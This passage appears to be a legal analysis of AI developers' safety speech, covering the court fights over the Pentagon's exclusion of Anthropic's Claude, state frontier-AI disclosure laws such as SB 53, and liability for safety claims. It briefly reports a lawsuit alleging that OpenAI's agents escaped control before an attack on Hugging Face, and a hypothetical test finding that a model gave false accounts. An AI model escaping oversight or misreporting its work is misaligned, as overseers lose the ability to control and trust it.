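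Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic the fair procedure required by the Fifth Amendment, and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under section 3252. She cancelled the section 3252 designation and permanently barred the agencies from enforcing the measures, but left the department free to choose another supplier. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), each of the three grounds would support this relief on its own. A higher court could therefore uphold the outcome without deciding anything about safety speech.

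### The D.C. Circuit's answer

The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks.

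Anthropic had argued that Congress meant hostile acts, since the same sentence mentions sabotage and malice. The majority thought motive irrelevant. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but said the definition turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

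The majority also saw a practical danger. Katsas wrote that the department reasonably worried that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he pointed to government users whose requests Claude had refused, and to a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports that Anthropic put in the record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January.

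Lin had taken a milder view of similar evidence. She noted that the refusals the government cited happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use of its model in the overseas operation.

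The majority rejected the retaliation claim because it found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and the exclusion. It concluded that the department had removed Claude because Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" clause. The department had never retaliated during Anthropic's years of public advocacy and had kept seeking a deal after the company published articles calling for limits on AI.

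Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of FASCSA. She argued that because "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", it should cover only deliberately subversive or deceptive acts like those. Anthropic had built its restrictions openly. Henderson warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor whose terms the Secretary dislikes must "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk becoming a designated security threat. Her argument would protect a developer's safety limits whether or not the developer spoke about them in public, but Congress could remove that protection by changing the statute.

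### Where the courts differ

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because they apply different statutes. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "subvert" a system, while FASCSA concerns what "any person" may do to "manipulate" a product. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about Section 3252, the narrower statute. Both courts accepted that Anthropic had not acted out of malice.

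The courts also reviewed sanctions of very different breadth. The FASCSA exclusion removes Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department. A contract dispute over military use can explain that exclusion, but not a ban covering every federal agency. In her earlier decision of 26 March, *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, Lin observed that the ban would stop even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. The order to private contractors was broader still.

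The other difficulty was the line between speech and conduct. Calvert's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* (April 2026) described Anthropic as claiming that it was punished for publicly expressing its safety views and for "sticking to" them. Expressing a view is speech, but sticking to it meant refusing a contract term and continuing to train Claude in a certain way. The D.C. Circuit treated the refusal as the cause of the exclusion and the training as the security risk. Lin found that the government had punished what Anthropic said about its limits. She did not hold that the refusal or the training was protected speech, and she accepted that the department could stop buying from a vendor whose terms it disliked.

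The rulings conflict over motive. Both courts considered that the department kept negotiating after Amodei had published his views. The D.C. Circuit concluded from this that the department did not mind the advocacy, while Lin concluded that the department could live with Anthropic's contract position and was punishing the publicity. The breadth of the other measures cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Lin also found the formal section 3252 designation retaliatory. Hegseth signed that designation and the FASCSA determination on the same day, after the same dispute, and it is hard to see why he would have been punishing speech with one and not the other.

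The D.C. Circuit may yet reconsider. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. Its petition challenges the reading of "manipulate" and the lack of prior notice, and argues that the panel ignored "straightforward evidence" of retaliation (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic can wait for the rehearing decision before it asks the Supreme Court to intervene.

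In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported on 28 August that the government was expected to appeal the final ruling as well. Until a higher court rules, Lin's decision binds the parties but does not bind other judges.

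### From an executive's essay to a system card

The speech in these cases was a chief executive's public advocacy, in an essay, an interview and a statement about a government policy. Neither court had to decide whether a test result in a system card gets as much protection. Some of a card plausibly would. In *Snyder* the Supreme Court judged whether speech was of public concern by its content, form and context. The content of the invented card's judgment that the risk of catastrophe is low, and of its call for compulsory outside testing, points to public concern. The card's form and context support that conclusion less, because a card accompanies a product.

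Whether a court calls the card commercial speech would probably matter less in a retaliation case than in a challenge to a law on false advertising. A retaliation plaintiff has to show only that the Constitution protects what it said, and truthful commercial speech has some protection. Suppose an agency cancelled a developer's contract because an official was angry that the developer's card had reported 12 false accounts in 400 test runs. If the figure was accurate, the developer should have a claim even if a court called the card commercial. Under *Pickering*, the developer would also have to show that the figure was a matter of public concern, which it could probably do when the public is arguing about whether AI models can be trusted.

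A retaliation claim would be much less useful to a developer pursued by a regulator over a false statement. To make a case like Anthropic's against California's suit, OpenAI would have to show that the state was punishing it for protected speech, and the state could answer that it would have sued over the allegedly misleading statements anyway. Lin also did not decide Anthropic's separate argument that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint, which could have led the court to apply strict scrutiny.

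A developer's safety publications can also be used as evidence against it, even when the government is not retaliating. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not forbid using a defendant's words to prove motive or intent. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the America First Policy Institute has pointed the full D.C. Circuit to Anthropic's statements about the threats from advanced AI. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Anthropic answered this concern in San Francisco by arguing that its rivals' models are equally opaque, and the government conceded the point there.

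Trained refusals are harder for a developer to explain away. The D.C. Circuit reads FASCSA to treat training a model to decline a task as manipulation, whatever the reason, and system cards often describe what a model will decline to do. National Law Review warns that the same reading could reach ordinary commercial features, such as a software company's ability to cut off customers who don't pay. A developer that sells to the military and publishes a full account of its model's refusals therefore gives the department evidence it could use to exclude the company.

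## Can the government require developers to publish safety documents?

A developer that fears the consequences of being open can stay silent unless a law requires it to publish. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for the most advanced AI models, and a developer could challenge any of them under the First Amendment right not to speak. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, strengthened the arguments for such a challenge. In a case about climate reports, it held that California can probably make companies publish facts about their own operations but probably cannot make them publish assessments of future risk. California's AI law, SB 53, requires developers to publish both kinds of information.

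### What the three laws require

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. All three cover companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later rounds of training on the same model. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

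The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

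Developers must publish the following:

| What the developer must publish | Who must do so | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Its web address and a way for people to contact it | Every covered developer | Fact |
| Each new model's release date, languages and types of output | Every covered developer | Fact |
| The model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use | Every covered developer | Fact |
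| A summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model | Large developers | Judgment |
| The results of those assessments | Large developers | Fact if a test score, judgment if a conclusion |
| How far outside evaluators took part | Large developers | Fact |
| Other steps it took to follow its framework | Large developers | Fact |
| Framework: how it uses national, international and industry standards | Large developers | Promise |
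| Framework: which abilities would be dangerous, and how it tests for them | Large developers | Judgment and promise |
| Framework: its safeguards, and how it reviews them before release or wide internal use | Large developers | Promise |
| Framework: how it uses outside assessors | Large developers | Promise |
| Framework: when and how it will update the framework | Large developers | Promise |
| Framework: how it secures its models against theft, handles critical incidents and enforces the framework internally | Large developers | Promise |
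| Framework: how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models | Large developers | Judgment and promise |
| Any material change to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days | Large developers | Promise, with a judgment in support |
| What kind of material it has redacted, and why | Any developer that redacts | Fact and judgment |
| A summary and a redacted copy of a yearly outside audit (Illinois only) | Large developers | The auditor's facts and judgments |

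The framework entries count as promises because each law requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes. None of the laws specifies which thresholds a developer must choose or how safe a model must be.

A developer may redact information when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

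Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties. California allows up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. All three acts apply these penalties only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must publish the model's release date and intended uses, but faces no fine under the acts if it doesn't.

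California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect a year later, except for Illinois's framework and audit duties, which follow in 2028. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the rewritten version as final. The bill that rewrote the act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires frameworks to describe the developer's practices "in detail" and lets a new office in the state's financial regulator consider further publication requirements.

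Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the act's yearly audit takes it significantly further than the other two laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, sees unredacted versions of what the developer has published, and must report any material departure from the act's publication and framework rules. The developer then has 30 days to put a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website. The act also calls for risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so that outsiders can check claims about models more easily.

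These laws would require a developer to publish at most three of the five sentences in the invented system card. Summaries of risk assessments often reach a conclusion like "We judge the risk of catastrophic harm to be low", and the promise about safeguards belongs in a framework. The count of 12 false accounts in 400 test runs would be required only if it formed part of a catastrophic-risk assessment, for example as evidence about whether the model could escape control. No state requires developers to publish the sales claim or the policy view.

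### From a lawyer's advertisement to reports on hate speech

Until recently, when a law made a business disclose facts, judges usually applied the lenient test from *Zauderer*, a case about an Ohio lawyer's advertisement. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have used it for warnings about cigarettes and sugar, labels showing where meat came from, and a federal requirement that companies explain why they buy back their own shares. A requirement to publish an AI model's test results would have fitted easily among these.

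Courts have never agreed on which disclosure laws the *Zauderer* test covers. Some apply it to any factual and uncontroversial disclosure about a product. Others apply intermediate scrutiny first and, if the law survives, see no need to decide whether *Zauderer* applies. A minority of judges would confine *Zauderer* to laws that correct misleading advertising, because the Supreme Court has never applied it to anything else.

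The Supreme Court narrowed the test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortions. The Court ruled for the clinics, holding that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

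Courts have been inconsistent on whether a scientific dispute makes a required disclosure controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's rule that shops must warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. Scientists disagreed about the danger, but the judges said the warning did not force shops to take sides in a "heated political controversy". Since then courts have rejected required cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disputed the risk. Scientists dispute the risk of an AI catastrophe at least as much.

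In 2024 the Ninth Circuit went further and held that some required reports are not commercial speech and are therefore subject to strict scrutiny. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned the California law that made social media companies report on content moderation. The judges suggested that a state could require a platform to publish its terms of service and existing moderation policies. They objected to California choosing subjects such as hate speech, racism and misinformation and making every company report on them.

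*NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided the same year, is closer to AI safety. California had required online services to report the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce those risks. The companies were describing their own products, and the state was trying to prevent harm, not to settle a political argument. The court still blocked the requirement because it made businesses "opine on and mitigate the risk" that children would see harmful content.

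A year later, however, the same court upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report on price increases, including the factors that contributed to them. It classed the reports as commercial speech. PhRMA, the drug makers' trade association, asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, *PhRMA v. O'Day*, with support from xAI. In June 2026 the Court asked the Solicitor General for the federal government's view. A Supreme Court ruling on what makes Oregon's reports commercial speech would probably also determine whether many AI disclosures count as commercial speech.

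### Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez

In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit considered required disclosures of both facts and judgments. California's governor signed two disclosure laws in October 2023. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change and what they are doing about them. According to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), the judges estimated that SB 253 covered about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

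The emissions law divides emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, and Scope 2 covers those from the electricity, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other upstream and downstream emissions, such as those of suppliers. The first reports on Scopes 1 and 2 were due on 10 November 2026, and Scope 3 reports in 2027.

The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued over California's climate disclosure laws in 2024, but the trial judge, Otis Wright, refused to block either law. Mondaq's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Requirements* (2025) reports that he treated both as compelling commercial speech and thought the emissions figures factual and uncontroversial enough for *Zauderer* to apply. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended the climate-risk law while it considered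 the appeal, and on 9 November 2026 it ruled by two votes to one.

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, held that Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports are commercial speech. They consist of facts about the company's own operations that investors can use when deciding where to invest. She compared them to "product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions may signal a risk of lower returns. No company had to accept blame for its emissions or endorse the state's climate policy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) notes that the majority applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the easier *Zauderer* test was available.

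The requirement probably survived intermediate scrutiny. California had substantial interests in informing investors and in cutting emissions, and it had studies finding that mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%. The business groups argued that the state could have limited the duty to public companies or produced its own estimates, but the majority did not think this test required either. It rejected California's third justification, that the reports would counter misleading environmental claims. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the record did not show that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people.

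The Scope 3 reporting rule failed strict scrutiny. The majority applied that test because it considered the reports, which concern other people's conduct, too remote from a company's own operations and investments to be commercial speech. A company would have to collect the figures from its suppliers and customers or estimate them from industry averages. Neither method was accurate enough to justify compulsion when the state could encourage voluntary reports or make its own estimates. California also had no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduced emissions. The possibility of state estimates had not defeated the Scope 1 and 2 rules under the easier test, so the outcome depended heavily on whether the reports counted as commercial speech.

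The climate-risk law failed too. It required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change should affect their business strategies. The majority described this as answering a "speculative and contested policy question" within a framework that the state had prescribed, which made the reports noncommercial speech. The law failed strict scrutiny because California could have offered incentives for voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly.

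Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that he would have blocked the whole emissions law, reasoning that a company's emissions figures do not become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful. None of the three judges would have let the climate-risk law take effect.

The ruling is preliminary and decided only who was likely to win. The trial court still has to rule on the merits and decide whether the Scope 3 rule is severable, meaning that the rest of the emissions law can survive without it. Either side had until 23 November to ask the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, unless the court extended the deadline.

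### xAI's challenge over training data

Courts are considering xAI's lawsuit to block California's AB 2013, a disclosure law written for AI that has been in force since January 2026. The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering its sources, its approximate size, how it serves the system's purpose, and whether it includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material.

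On 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction. He thought the law probably regulated commercial speech, because the information would help the public compare models on the market. xAI argued that the law's real aim was to eliminate bias in training data, which would have made it more like the law in the social media case. Bernal answered that the references to bias in the legislative record came from a supporter's testimony, and that the statute did not require developers to discuss bias.

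The judge was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only against misleading advertising. He decided it was too early to say whether the law required more disclosure than necessary, and he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning in the end.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, nine days after the climate ruling in *Sanchez*, which should help California. A training-data summary consists almost entirely of facts about how a company built a product it sells, whereas the emissions figures were useful mainly to investors. Even Bennett's objection is weaker against a disclosure that helps customers choose what to buy. xAI's best remaining argument is probably that California asked for too much, a question *Sanchez* does not settle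 for other laws.

### Facts and forecasts in SB 53

The factual parts of SB 53 look safe under *Sanchez*. A model's release date, its languages, the involvement of outside evaluators and its test scores are all facts about the developer's own product and conduct. A developer's measurement of how often its model completed the steps of a cyberattack in its own laboratory is much like a Scope 1 figure, which covers a company's direct emissions. This is true even if the score is unflattering, because emissions figures could embarrass companies too.

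An assessment of catastrophic risk looks more like a climate-risk report. A developer has to estimate the likelihood of a kind of event that has rarely or never happened, and decide how much danger is acceptable. People disagree about those questions on political as well as technical grounds. Much of the estimate also concerns other people's behaviour. Even if a model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon, the chance that somebody will use that help to kill more than 50 people depends on other people's intentions and skills. The majority in *Sanchez* distrusted Scope 3 reports partly because companies were reporting on conduct they did not control.

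The frameworks fall between the two. Where a framework describes how a developer already protects its models from theft, it resembles the existing policies that the *X Corp.* judges thought a state could make platforms publish. The act goes further for a company that had not already written such a policy, because the company must write one on ten topics that the legislature chose. *Sanchez* adds a difficulty, because the court found the whole climate-risk law likely unconstitutional, including the part that required companies to report the measures they had taken to reduce their risks.

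### California's answers

California can argue that SB 53 concerns the developer's own product. It requires a developer to describe the harm its product might cause, as safety warnings ordinarily do, whereas the climate-risk law required a company to predict how climate change would affect its business. The majority in *Sanchez* compared the rule it upheld to product warnings. A customer deciding whether to give an AI model access to its computers would clearly find the developer's view of the danger useful.

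*NetChoice v. Bonta* weakens this answer because it also involved companies reporting on the dangers of their own services. California could distinguish that case because it concerned harmful content, which is mostly other people's speech, whereas SB 53 is about weapons, crime and loss of control. But a model helps with a weapon by producing text. If Barthold is right that the First Amendment protects what models write, a challenger could argue that SB 53 also makes companies judge whether speech is harmful. The act reduces this overlap by excluding risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form.

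The state can also argue that developers choose their own frameworks. A developer sets its own thresholds and tests and reaches its own conclusion, which may be that the risk is negligible. The act doesn't require it to agree with the legislature that catastrophe is a serious possibility. This clearly distinguishes SB 53 from the social media law, which dictated the categories, but less so from the climate-risk law. That law didn't tell companies how large their risks were either, and it still failed because companies had to answer the question. SB 53 also sets the question, since the legislature decided how many casualties or how much damage makes a catastrophe, and which three kinds of event count.

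A subtler argument separates the duty to assess from the duty to publish. If a state may require developers to assess their models, as a regulation of conduct, then a developer that writes at release "we assessed the risk and concluded that it was low" is reporting a fact about what it did. But any compelled opinion could be recast as a fact in this way, including those in the climate-risk reports. A court would probably accept the argument for statements that an assessment took place and what methods were used, but hesitate to accept it for the conclusion.

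If all of these answers fail, the risk summaries face strict scrutiny. California would have a stronger interest than it had in the climate case, since preventing mass deaths is about as compelling as state interests get. But it would have difficulty showing that publication is necessary. While studies of emissions reporting helped save the Scope 1 and 2 rules, it is hard to imagine a study showing that published risk summaries prevent disasters that have not yet happened.

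A challenger would also propose less restrictive alternatives. The state could encourage voluntary disclosure, but the legislature found that some companies reported too little under a voluntary system. The state could test models itself, but it would need access to them and qualified staff. The alternative hardest for the state to answer is confidential reporting, which SB 53 already uses. Large developers send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and a judge might ask why that isn't enough for models they release. California could reply that people outside the company use released models and need the information to protect themselves.

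The factual items would probably survive a challenge in the Ninth Circuit, but the developer's conclusions about catastrophic risk might well not. Sokhansanj and Arnold, writing before *Sanchez*, advised legislators to require facts instead of judgments, connect disclosures to products, and avoid making companies adopt the state's framing of contested issues. A legislature that followed this advice could require a developer to publish its tests, methods and scores, but not its conclusions. Experts could still reach their own conclusions, but most readers would lose the part of the disclosure they can understand.

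If a court struck down SB 53's risk summary requirement, the rest of the law could survive because it has a severability clause. California's emissions law has one too, but the Ninth Circuit still sent the question of severability back to the trial judge. New York and Illinois are in other federal circuits, where judges may find *Sanchez* persuasive but do not have to follow it.

Illinois's audit requirement raises a separate problem because a developer must publish someone else's assessment of its compliance on its own website. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are more cautious about disclosures that undercut a company's own message, as an unfavourable audit would. However, whether a developer complied with stated rules is closer to a factual question than how likely a catastrophe is. Illinois could also avoid most of the objection by publishing the report itself.

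### Federal moves against state disclosure laws

The federal government may also oppose these laws. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list the state laws the department considered onerous, including any that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

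An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration needs an act of Congress, a valid regulation or a court ruling. A First Amendment claim is an awkward basis for a federal lawsuit, because the right belongs to the company that has to speak. The government can more easily support a company's own case, and it can use the Solicitor General's brief on Oregon's drug-price law to argue for a narrow definition of commercial speech.

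SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. An agency that wanted information about a model kept secret could therefore require that in its contract with the developer. The Department of War showed during its dispute with Anthropic that it cares a lot about such terms.

According to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed the state laws' shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". Congress could also write its own standard. A bipartisan House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for the data used to train high-impact models. Those rules would have to satisfy the First Amendment too, and a federal duty to publish assessments of catastrophic risk would be open to the same objection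 as California's.

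## When can a developer be sued over its safety statements?

SB 53 requires developers to publish safety documents and forbids them to mislead people about catastrophic risk, in those documents or anywhere else. That rule is new and narrow. Older laws against deceptive business practices and defamation also apply to the documents, and California relied on those older laws when it sued OpenAI in November.

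### SB 53's ban on false statements

According to AGORA's copy, the act forbids every covered developer to make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such a statement about whether they are following their own frameworks. The ban extends beyond required documents, so a developer could break it in a blog post or through a chief executive who speaks for the company in an interview.

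An exception, summarised by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon, uses a faulty configuration by mistake, and publishes a score that is too low. If the developer ran its usual checks and they were sensible, the exception should apply. If an engineer had reported the fault before publication and nobody looked into it, the statement was probably unreasonable, even if the people who signed it believed it.

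As with the act's publication duties, only the attorney general can seek a penalty for violating the ban, and only from large developers. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. The exception covers only statements, so a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined even if it honestly believed it was complying.

The exception was a late change to the bill, which the governor signed in September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed it among the changes made by that month to address opponents' concerns, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still objected that the bill risked "punishing good-faith developers for technical mistakes". They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could act, but the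 legislature did not grant this.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from *knowingly* making false or materially misleading statements in or about the documents it had to produce. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* treated this as similar to the ban in an early version of SB 53, but the two differed in scope. New York's ban would not have covered a careless, honest error, or a lie in an interview that had nothing to do with the required documents. The rewritten act instead has a rule modelled on California's.

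### A rule that depends on the subject

A judge applying SB 53's ban has to decide whether a statement is about catastrophic risk or a framework for managing it, but not whether the system card containing it is an advertisement or a piece of research. SB 53 therefore already has a subject-matter tier, a level of legal protection that depends on what a statement is about.

The tier is small because the act counts only mass casualties and very large losses as catastrophic. Neither the ban nor the exception covers a developer's claim about how often its chatbot gives bad medical advice.

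The exception also gives no protection against other laws, because the act preserves existing duties and remedies. A developer would have difficulty arguing that the legislature has approved honest and reasonable statements and so protected them from California's general unfair-competition law. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the state's supreme court held that a legislature protects conduct from that law by permitting it, and that leaving conduct out of some other prohibition does not permit it. SB 53 only leaves honest and reasonable statements out of its own ban.

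### Deceptive business practices

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. In its 1983 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, said that a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material to their choices. The agency does not have to prove intent to deceive. It also takes the position that a company making an objective claim about a product implies that it already had a reasonable basis for the claim. In 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when testing showed 53% on general-purpose text.

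Only the FTC can sue under section 5, and it usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek large fines if the company violates it.

California's law is easier to use. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a practice only has to be likely to deceive the public to count as "fraudulent". A separate false-advertising law also requires that the company knew, or with reasonable care should have known, that the statement was misleading. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. The usual defence is that a reasonable consumer would not have been misled. Anthropic argued this about its terms in a subscriber's suit over how much extra use its paid plans include, according to Mealey's *Anthropic* (2026).

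Public prosecutors can ask for up to $2,500 per violation, far less than SB 53's $1 million, but there is no overall cap, and courts may count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

### When a promise becomes enforceable

The best precedents for safety frameworks are privacy policies. American companies published these largely by choice in the 1990s, and the FTC then began to sue companies that did not follow them. Snapchat, for example, told users that their messages would disappear, but recipients had several simple ways to keep them. In 2014 the company settled FTC charges that it had deceived its users.

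Snapchat did not have to promise anything about deletion, but once it had, users could reasonably take the promise as a description of how the product worked. A company is therefore most exposed to legal action when it breaks a promise that is specific, still in force and important to its users. "We monitor every test of a model with advanced hacking skills" is specific enough to enforce, while "We take safety seriously" is too vague.

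A developer is no longer bound by a promise if it openly changes the promise before changing its practice. SB 53 also allows this if a large developer publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

California is suing OpenAI largely over its safety promises. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The state also says that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. It is seeking injunctions, an order making OpenAI give up its profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as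 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Bonta has not explained the choice, but it helps the state, which does not have to show that OpenAI's assurances concerned a catastrophe as SB 53 defines one. OpenAI also cannot rely on SB 53's good-faith exception.

Other states are making similar claims. In June the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI, accusing it of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. The suit also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant. PPC Land (2026) reports that the suit's ten counts include fraudulent misrepresentation and that it seeks up to $10,000 per violation.

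### Why honest mistakes are sometimes protected

These laws can punish honest errors because the Constitution does not protect false or misleading commercial speech. The rule is different for public debate. The leading case, *New York Times v. Sullivan*, concerned a 1960 advertisement in the newspaper that supported the civil rights movement. The advertisement contained several mistakes, such as saying that the police had arrested Martin Luther King Jr. seven times when they had arrested him four times. L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, won $500,000 in libel damages, but the Supreme Court overturned the award. It reasoned that mistakes are inevitable in free debate, and that people who have to guarantee every fact will keep quiet even when they are right.

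The Court later went further in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), when it struck down a federal law against lying about military honours. The defendant, a member of a California water board, knew that his claim to hold the Medal of Honor was false, but the law did not require that the lie cheat or harm anyone.

If a court decided that a published judgment about catastrophic risk was part of a public debate rather than commercial speech, California might struggle to justify a fine under SB 53 for a mistake that was honest but unreasonable. The state could answer that the developer controls nearly all the evidence and that people may be hurt if they rely on a false reassurance. No court has ruled on the question.

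### Naming other people in a report

A developer can be sued for defamation over an incident or misuse report that accuses somebody else. The plaintiff must show that the developer made a false and damaging statement about them to others. The plaintiff must also prove fault, and the degree required depends on who they are.

- **Public officials and public figures** must prove "actual malice". Despite the name, this has nothing to do with spite. It means that the speaker knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it and published it anyway.
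- **Private people and businesses**, when the subject is of public concern, must prove that the statement was false and, in most states, that the speaker was careless. They can recover for actual harm, but need actual malice to win punitive damages.
- **Private plaintiffs in matters of no public concern** have the easiest task, though a report of AI-assisted crime will rarely be in this group.

A misuse report might say that a named marketing firm used the developer's chatbot to write fraudulent emails, when criminals had in fact stolen the firm's account. A small firm could win a defamation suit by proving that the developer should have checked for a stolen password, but a famous company would probably lose unless the developer had suspected the theft.

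A developer has less protection if its report is really promotion. In 2001 the Fifth Circuit considered a case in which distributors for Amway had spread a false rumour linking its competitor Procter & Gamble to Satanism. The court held that Procter & Gamble would not have to prove actual malice if the distributors had acted for commercial reasons. A developer that accuses a rival of stealing its technology and repeats the accusation to customers runs the same risk.

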